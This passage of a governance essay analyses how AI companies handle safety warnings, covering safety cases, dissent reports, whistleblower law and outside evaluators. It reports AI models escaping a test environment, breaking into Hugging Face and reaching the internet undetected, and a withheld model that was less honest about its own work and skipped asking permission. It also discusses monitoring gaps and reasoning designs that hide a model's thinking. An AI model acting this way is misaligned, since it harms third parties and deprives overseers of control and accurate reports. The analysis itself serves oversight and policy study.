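2. Someone else writes a *dissent report*, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
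4. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.

Under the last rule, the run stops if nobody answers an alert. The rule addresses a problem that earlier organisations had with warnings. For example, the requests to photograph *Columbia*'s wing lapsed because nobody was obliged to answer them.

The dissent report has the same weakness as the devil's advocate. Its writer is assigned to object, so readers learn nothing from the mere fact that she does. But she can examine the evidence herself, and the team must answer what she finds, which avoids two of the ways assigned criticism turns into a ritual.

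The vetoes help more when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers spots a seriously flawed safety case two times in three. If they judge independently, all three miss the flaw only 4% of the time. If they all rely on the same document and it misleads them in the same way, they miss it 33% of the time. A good dissent report could therefore help more than a fourth reviewer. Vetoes also stop sound runs. If each reviewer independently objects to one sound case in ten, the three together block 27% of sound runs, which is reasonable only if a pause does little harm compared with an accident.

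It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI has put into practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and the guidelines as initial. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, which leaves open who decides when it does.

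### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. The original version committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February. In version 3.1, the company later clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

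A policy that allows a company to pause is much weaker than one that commits it to pausing. The company could pause without any policy, and a manager under pressure to launch can choose not to. The argument for leaving the choice open is that nobody can write a good rule for models that don't exist yet, and a bad rule might force a pause that achieves nothing.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer from the original policy. The officer and the chief executive had the final say on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and staff could report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic published new rules that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help people who believe they need solid data before they speak up.

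A channel for reporting policy breaches, whether at Anthropic or at OpenAI, covers only some of the doubts that matter. An engineer may think that the company has followed its policy exactly and that the model is dangerous anyway. She has no breach to report, but she still needs a way to raise her doubt with the people deciding, and a rule that they must answer it. OpenAI's dissent report comes closer to this, although it gives the job of dissenting to one chosen person.

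The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also relied on safety cases. Once a model reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, an internal governance body had to find its safety case adequate before general release.

### Two employees' emails about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that all of them had a reduced tendency to refuse cyberattacks.

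Frenkel, Volz and Freedman later reported in the New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*) that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the version in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

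OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company was committed to safety, took any concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised a need to move faster on security. As the Times reports it, this reply neither confirms nor denies the exchange of emails. The reporters saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. (The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

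The company has confirmed the gap the employees were worried about. The Next Web reports that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

Monitoring might have prevented the break-in. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the monitoring system it built afterwards, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This result probably overstates the system's ability, because its designers already knew what this attack looked like. A better test came in September, when another model reached the internet during training and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. But according to the Times, a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone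 undetected.

This looks like a failure at the third of the five steps from knowledge to decision. The employees had noticed the problem and told people with the power to fix it, so fear and futility didn't keep them quiet. The executives' reported reason was the schedule, which means they were treating *D*, the cost of delay, as large in the rule for when a delay is worthwhile.

They may have been answering the wrong question, though, because the employees were asking for monitoring, and a company can often monitor a test without stopping it. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. Suppose a series of tests costs $10 million and monitoring adds $2 million. If an escape would cost the company $100 million, monitoring pays for itself once it cuts the chance of one by more than two percentage points.

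The emails may also have fallen outside the formal procedure, because the *Preparedness Framework* focuses mainly on deployments and this decision was about how to run a test. The Times's sources said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions. There is no public evidence that either the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee heard about the emails. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that the board's committee supedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. That power is of little use if nobody tells the committee about a problem.

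Outsiders had similar trouble getting heard. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. Warnings that depend on such contacts will often not get through. When another group, Hacktron, showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised.

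An older and weaker example of schedule pressure comes from OpenAI. Ayag, writing for Rappler, summarises a Washington Post report in which three anonymous employees said that the company had rushed safety tests to release its GPT-4o model in May 2024. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the work might have been too stressful for staff. Planning a party early proves little, since companies can cancel parties, but a fixed date makes a delay harder for whoever has to announce it.

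### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. In November OpenAI confirmed on its site that it had held the model back, and gave it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

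In this case researchers' concerns reached the people who decided, and the release didn't happen. People who study candour hope for this outcome, but the case was a fairly easy test.

The tests showed a decline, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a feeling that something was off. The decision would have been harder if the model had worried experienced testers but scored well. OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so customers already had a strong model, and it hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. The faults would have annoyed users as well as endangering them, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Waiting may therefore have been both the safer and the more profitable choice.

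The public record doesn't show who recommended holding the model back, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the chief executive had to overrule somebody. The company might have cancelled such a model even without the July break-in, so the decision doesn't establish that the break-in made managers more willing to listen.

Few of the links between these episodes and the research on groups are firmly established:

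| Episode | Possible link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about monitoring | Employees raised a concern, and executives put the release date first | Documented, in messages that reporters saw but OpenAI hasn't confirmed |
| Emails about monitoring | Repeated brush-offs taught staff that speaking up was futile | Conjecture (employees reported brush-offs, but these ones kept raising concerns) |
| Emails about monitoring | Powerful people gave advice too little weight | Consistent with the record, but so is a simple misjudgement of the risk |
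| Emails about monitoring | Groupthink or group polarisation among executives | Conjecture |
| GPT-4o launch in 2024 | A deadline cut testing short | Consistent with the record, though OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns helped to stop a release | Documented |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The company needed less evidence because waiting was cheap | Consistent with the record |
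| GPT-6.1 Astra | The July break-in made managers listen | Conjecture |

Groupthink remains a conjecture in AI companies' safety decisions, as it does in the UK's preparations for Covid-19, because nobody has shown that people suppressed their doubts.

### Staff surveys as evidence

Both the emails and the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from people who chose to speak. A company can also ask its staff directly what a model can do, and some of the thresholds seem suited to this. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. No automated test measures that well. People who work with the model every day may be better judges of it, and each of them has seen different successes and failures, so a survey could collect facts that a meeting would miss.

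Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a new model could do a junior colleague's job. Three details affect how useful the answers are.

The first issue is who gets asked. If one in seven of the company's researchers thought the answer was yes, a random sample of 20 would still all say no about 5% of the time, so a unanimous no is less decisive than it sounds. Companies also may not choose at random. The model's heaviest users know its limits best, but they may also be the people who like it most.

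The wording of the question also matters. An honest researcher might answer no to "Could it do the job today?" and yes to "Could it do the job within three months, with better tools?" A company that wants warning before it crosses a threshold should ask the second question.

Following up on only some of the answers can also skew the result. Suppose five of the 20 say yes, which would mean costly new safeguards, and a manager goes back to those five to check that they understood the question. If one person in five changes their mind when asked again, whichever answer they gave first, the count falls to four. Had the manager gone back to everybody, one of the five would still have switched to no, but three of the other 15 would have switched to yes, and the count would have risen to seven. The manager may have been sincere, since people naturally check the answers that surprise them, and those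 are often the answers they would rather not hear.

The Delphi method can get around this if the facilitator asks everyone for reasons, not only the five who said yes. The reasons matter more than the count because if the 15 who said no are all thinking of the same failed demonstration, their answers amount to one piece of evidence, while one of the five may have watched the model finish a week's work overnight.

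Even in a well-run survey, employees are judging a model that their own company wants to sell, and they know which answer would delay the launch. Anonymity reduces the risk to their careers, but it can't remove their interest in the company's success.

### Why lessons from aviation and medicine may not transfer

Much of the evidence on speaking up and checklists comes from hospitals and airlines. AI companies differ from both in several ways that affect how far that evidence applies to them.

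AI companies have few comparable past cases. The Ontario study of surgical checklists covered more than 200,000 operations, whereas an AI company may release a handful of major models a year. If each launch carried a 10% risk of disaster, 30 launches would still all go well about 4% of the time, so 30 safe launches would only rule out risks of about 10% or more per launch. To rule out a risk of 0.5% per launch with similar confidence, the company would need about 600 safe launches. By then the early launches would be weak evidence about the latest model. OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

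Experts also disagree about the probabilities far more than engineers usually do about aircraft. Suppose a delay would cost $1 billion and remove the risk of a disaster costing $200 billion. The company should wait if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5%. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, the decision depends on whom the company believes, and no test it can run this month will show who is right. Methods that weight people by their forecasting record won't help much either, for the same reason they fail with battery fires.

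This problem is less severe for smaller incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Times counted only a dozen or so in which OpenAI's systems hacked, tried to breach or otherwise misbehaved, but either number is enough to learn from. A company could ask its staff to predict how many agents will get out of their test environments next quarter, then check who was right.

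Competition can make a safety delay less worthwhile. A surgeon who pauses to check a patient's name doesn't lose the operation to a more careless surgeon, but an AI company that waits may give a rival time to catch up. Suppose a delay would lower the risk from the company's own model from 3% to 1%, and the drawbacks of waiting outweigh any reduction smaller than 1.5 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile because it lowers the risk by two points. But suppose there is also a one in four chance that waiting leads a rival to rush out a model that adds four points of risk. The rival's model then adds one point on average, which leaves a net reduction of one point, so the delay is no longer worthwhile.

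The argument is valid but dangerously convenient. A manager who wants to launch will easily believe that a rival is reckless, and nobody in the room can check the rival's plans. If two companies each reason this way about the other, both will launch too soon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows a version of the argument. The company may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the competitor.

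According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI says its autumn pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. OpenAI has an interest in having its rivals follow the same rules, but shared standards would also make it easier for its staff to argue for a delay.

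AI companies may attract staff who already believe in the project. If half of all qualified engineers thought the risks of building these companies' models were acceptable, and those engineers were five times as likely as the rest to take a job at an AI company, then 83% of the staff would think the risks acceptable before any discussion or pressure. An employee who disagreed might conclude that she had misjudged the risk, even though her colleagues' agreement partly reflected who had applied. This is conjecture, since no survey measures the effect, and some people join these companies because the risks worry them. Airlines and hospitals also attract people who believe in the work, but hardly anyone there thinks that flying or medicine should stop.

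Despite these differences, it can still be useful to collect judgements privately, answer objections in writing and name the person who must respond to an alert. Those remedies don't depend on having hundreds of past cases, but AI companies lack a way to tell from their outcomes whether the remedies are working.

### Which warnings become public

The public hears about ignored warnings mainly after something has gone wrong. The two employees' emails would probably have stayed private if no model had broken into Hugging Face. Readers therefore cannot tell from news reports how often a company handles warnings well.

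Suppose staff at one company give ten correct warnings in a year, and managers act on eight. Staff at a second company give only two, and managers ignore both. Each company has two accidents, and newspapers publish two stories about ignored warnings at each. From outside, the companies look identical, although the first acts on 80% of correct warnings and the second on none. Staff at the second may also be more reluctant to speak up, since they gave so few warnings.

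Mistaken warnings also go unreported. If managers at the first company ignored 50 other objections that were wrong, they may have been exercising good judgement, but reporters won't cover those decisions because the faults didn't exist. Correct warnings can go unreported too, when a company ignores them and gets lucky.

The bias can also make companies look better than they are, because they like to announce decisions that reflect well on them. OpenAI told the public that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It would have had less reason to mention a model it had released over researchers' objections without visible harm.

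A complete register of serious warnings, including what managers decided and why, would let someone estimate these rates. OpenAI's promise to document its advisory group's decisions is a start, but that record would leave out warnings that never reach the group, and the two emails may not have reached it. The Californian lawsuit could make more documents public, but each side's lawyers will choose the ones that help their case.

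## Whether AI company staff can speak freely

Many warnings stay private because the people who could give them have something to lose. The battery engineer risked a promotion worth $15,000. A researcher at a frontier AI company can have far more at stake, because much of her pay may come as equity, a share in the company that could be worth millions. The equity normally *vests*, or becomes hers, in instalments on set dates over several years. If the company dismisses her, she usually loses whatever hasn't vested.

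### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, had to choose between nearly $2 million and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

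Agreements like this also mislead outsiders. Outsiders may be mildly reassured if ten former employees say nothing bad about a company's safety record. But if all ten have promised not to, outsiders can learn nothing from their silence, and won't realise this unless they know about the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Verge Today. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, set up a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate against those who did. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators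 Demand Answers from OpenAI*), and five lawmakers asked OpenAI whether its agreements stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. That August, Sam Altman said OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the terms that let it cancel vested equity (his post is reported on CapEdge).

This made it less risky to criticise OpenAI after leaving. It did less to protect current employees, who could still lose their jobs and unvested equity.

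### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report.

All three had worked on monitoring what AI models are thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. Over the summer, some staff at AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, helped write a similar one, and discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also showed the second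 proposal to Greenblatt, without company secrets and after getting permission to talk to him.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and had argued internally that METR needed more access. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

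OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, gives both sides, and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the company's statement:

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
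| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled it, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | It hadn't approved Signal, but that wasn't the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove it, then opened a message by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't the problem |
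| Explanation given | Nothing in writing | A thorough investigation, whose details it keeps private |

Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the post in which he replied that "talking to METR was my job".

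Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Before the dismissals, Balesni had said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A company that wanted to silence critics could have acted sooner. But a company might tolerate such statements and still punish staff who talk to outside investigators. It is also odd that OpenAI gave the three so little explanation if the breach was clear.

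The denials are weak evidence. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said it supports open discussion whether or not it does. The researchers would also probably have called the dismissals a pretext in either case, since people rarely think they deserved to be fired.

OpenAI's treatment of other people who did the same things would be better evidence. If colleagues with no record of criticism also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company was enforcing its rules selectively. If it fired them too, the rules are a more plausible explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which happened. It is also unclear what information the company thinks the three mishandled, and what it meant by a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described.

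On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns the company's cyber incidents, not the dismissals, and no court has tested its claims (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

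### What colleagues conclude from a dismissal

The dismissals could make other staff less candid even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because people decide whether to speak based on what they think will happen to them.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer thinks the company is probably being honest, but sees a 30% chance that it fired the three for speaking out. If it did, she reckons that raising a serious concern would carry a 10% risk of losing her job and $500,000 in unvested equity. Her overall risk is 30% × 10%, or 3%, so her expected loss is $15,000. If speaking up is worth $10,000 to her, she will stay quiet. She would speak up only if she put the chance that OpenAI fired the three for speaking out below 20%.

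So OpenAI doesn't have to convince her completely, but its word alone won't be enough. thezvi suggests the company needs to send signals that are hard to fake. For example, it could promote someone who has publicly criticised it.

Vague rules make this worse, because "breach of trust" could cover almost any contact with an outsider, and a cautious person may avoid all of it. If OpenAI had said that it fires people for discussing its model designs on unapproved apps, staff could avoid that and still talk to METR about everything else. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. This seems easy to do, since OpenAI could write such rules without revealing anything about the three.

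There is little direct evidence that staff have become more afraid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is reporting private conversations and is a party to the dispute. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the letter's claim that abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". thezvi noticed that current staff weren't commenting on the case at all. They may be afraid, but lawyers may also have told them not to comment, or they may not know what happened. An anonymous survey would be more informative, particularly if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

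### Resigning and signing letters

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can complain, which he called *voice*, or leave, which he called *exit*. Safety researchers at AI companies have often done both, complaining as they left.

According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, though the company had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control more capable future systems, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning spread widely, and the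 chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of slowing down.

A resignation attracts attention partly because it is stronger evidence of worry than a statement alone, since few people would give up a well-paid job over a concern they didn't hold.

A critic who resigns is no longer in the meetings where she might have changed something. Suppose 30% of the staff at a large company have serious doubts about its safety, and two thirds of them leave. The share of doubters falls to 12.5%, and the chance that a randomly chosen committee of five includes at least one doubter falls from 83% to 49%. The next safety decision may therefore be worse, even if the resignations persuade the public that there is a problem. Group polarisation may also make the remaining staff even surer that the company is safe.

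Signing a joint letter lets people object without leaving. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, staff from the main AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at such companies.

If companies were willing to punish five people over a letter, each signatory would face an average risk of 50% with ten names and 0.4% with 1,386. Organisers face more risk than others because they stand out. Wang, for example, coined the term "pacing", though nobody has shown that this contributed to her dismissal. People who sign first are also more exposed than those who join later. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them only once they have, say, 500.

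A letter can also correct pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who thought she was almost alone in wanting a slowdown now knows of more than a thousand others. But a long list of names reveals less about what people believe when they feel they have to sign. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom it had just fired. So many signed that the few who didn't, apparently including Kokotajlo and Leike, stood out.

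Joint letters work only for views that many people already hold. If only one engineer has seen the log showing that two test units ran hot, nobody can collect a thousand signatures for that claim. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring also had a specific fact about particular tests, so somebody had to raise it under their own name.

The effect of the July letter is hard to judge. The letter, the METR report and Coxon's resignation all came within about two months. The chief executives endorsed pacing after that, and any of the three could have been the main reason.

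### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that this didn't help them, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. Newer laws partly fill this gap. The table compares California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, with the EU's rules and a bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act:

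| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond to a specific danger |
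| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Depends on the member state, but the employer must prove that a dismissal had another cause | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

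This part of California's law covers only staff responsible for managing risk, so it excludes an engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility, even if she is the only one who has noticed a problem. The law defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A worry that next year's designs will be harder to monitor may not count as a specific danger, however important it is.

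None of the three clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 might cover Balesni's discussion with a senior executive if it met the other conditions, but the law doesn't list METR or Redwood Research as recipients. European law allows public disclosure mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It probably does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco, since she would have to seek a remedy under the law of an EU country.

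Even a covered employee has to show that her dismissal was connected to what she said. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Although the timing looks suspicious, timing alone is weak evidence when an employee objects often, because someone who raises a concern every month will have raised one in the month before she is fired, whatever the reason for the firing.

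SB 53 makes this easier by dividing the burden of proof. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have, the company loses, although it would have won under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". The stricter standard has no fixed number but is clearly higher than 60%.

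The law also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must tell the person every month what it is doing about the report, so the process addresses the belief that speaking up is futile as well as the fear of doing so. The company must show reports to its directors at least every quarter.

Little is known about how much people use such channels. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports his office receives, but the number of reports will be hard to interpret. A company with no reports might have no problems, or its staff might be too frightened to report them, as in the hospital units that recorded few medication errors.

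The federal bill would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will have new majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill has support from both parties, so it isn't clear that the change of control matters much.

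Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a separate package of federal AI legislation would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Staff could gain or lose from this, depending on whether the federal version keeps protections like California's.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards, for example, could help someone do so before the company has fixed the problem.

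A leak can also harm safety by starting a race. After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but worried that it might push the whole industry towards models that nobody can monitor. If rivals believe a less transparent design gave OpenAI an advantage, they may copy it, even if the person who leaked it meant to warn of its dangers.

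Managers also share less with their staff when they expect their remarks to be leaked to the press, and the researchers who most need the information may be the first to lose it. OpenAI said in its statement that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust", which is self-serving but true.

Still, the argument for secrecy is stronger for some information than for other information. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, and that a company wants to tell six outside evaluators who are as careful as its own staff:

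| Insiders who know | Chance of a leak without the evaluators | Chance of a leak with them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% |

Telling the evaluators a secret doubles the risk of a leak if only five people already know it, but makes almost no difference if hundreds do. This assumes that the evaluators are equally careful, which may be generous. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

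### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A company can also let a few outsiders see its secrets and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's internal design. METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR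 agrees with the removal.

That last right makes the redactions much less harmful. If a company quietly deletes the worst of ten findings from a report, readers see nine minor problems and feel reassured. If the evaluator can add that the company removed a serious finding for reasons she doesn't accept, readers know to ask about it, even though they don't know what it was.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower levels. Evaluators at the higher of these get more limited information but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

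OpenAI ran a smaller pilot, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The three researchers OpenAI fired had feared that it would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. The pilot's publication on 22 October and OpenAI's promise of further contracts suggest that it hasn't, although the work may well have begun before the dismissals.

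Deeper access should let evaluators answer harder questions. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was brief. Casar pointed out to OpenAI in September that METR had listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. It is too early to say how much the Anthropic arrangement adds. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report in October and November, but it was reviewing such reports before it had this access.

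These arrangements also give staff someone new to talk to. An Anthropic employee can take a doubt to a METR evaluator, who doesn't decide her pay or promotion. The company encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, but it can withdraw this permission. The evaluators need the company's goodwill too. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and METR had recently raised commitments of around $71 million, which should make it easier to refuse bad terms. But METR would still lose its access if the company ended the arrangement, and a harsh report might make that more likely.

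Anthropic also tells its staff not to share details of model architectures with METR, because it thinks those details are especially likely to leak. But Balesni and Korbak were worried specifically about a change of architecture. An Anthropic researcher who learned that a new design would hide more of a model's reasoning could presumably tell METR she was concerned, but not show why. If dozens of insiders already know the design, showing it to one or two evaluators under stricter rules would add little risk of a leak and would let them check whether she was right.
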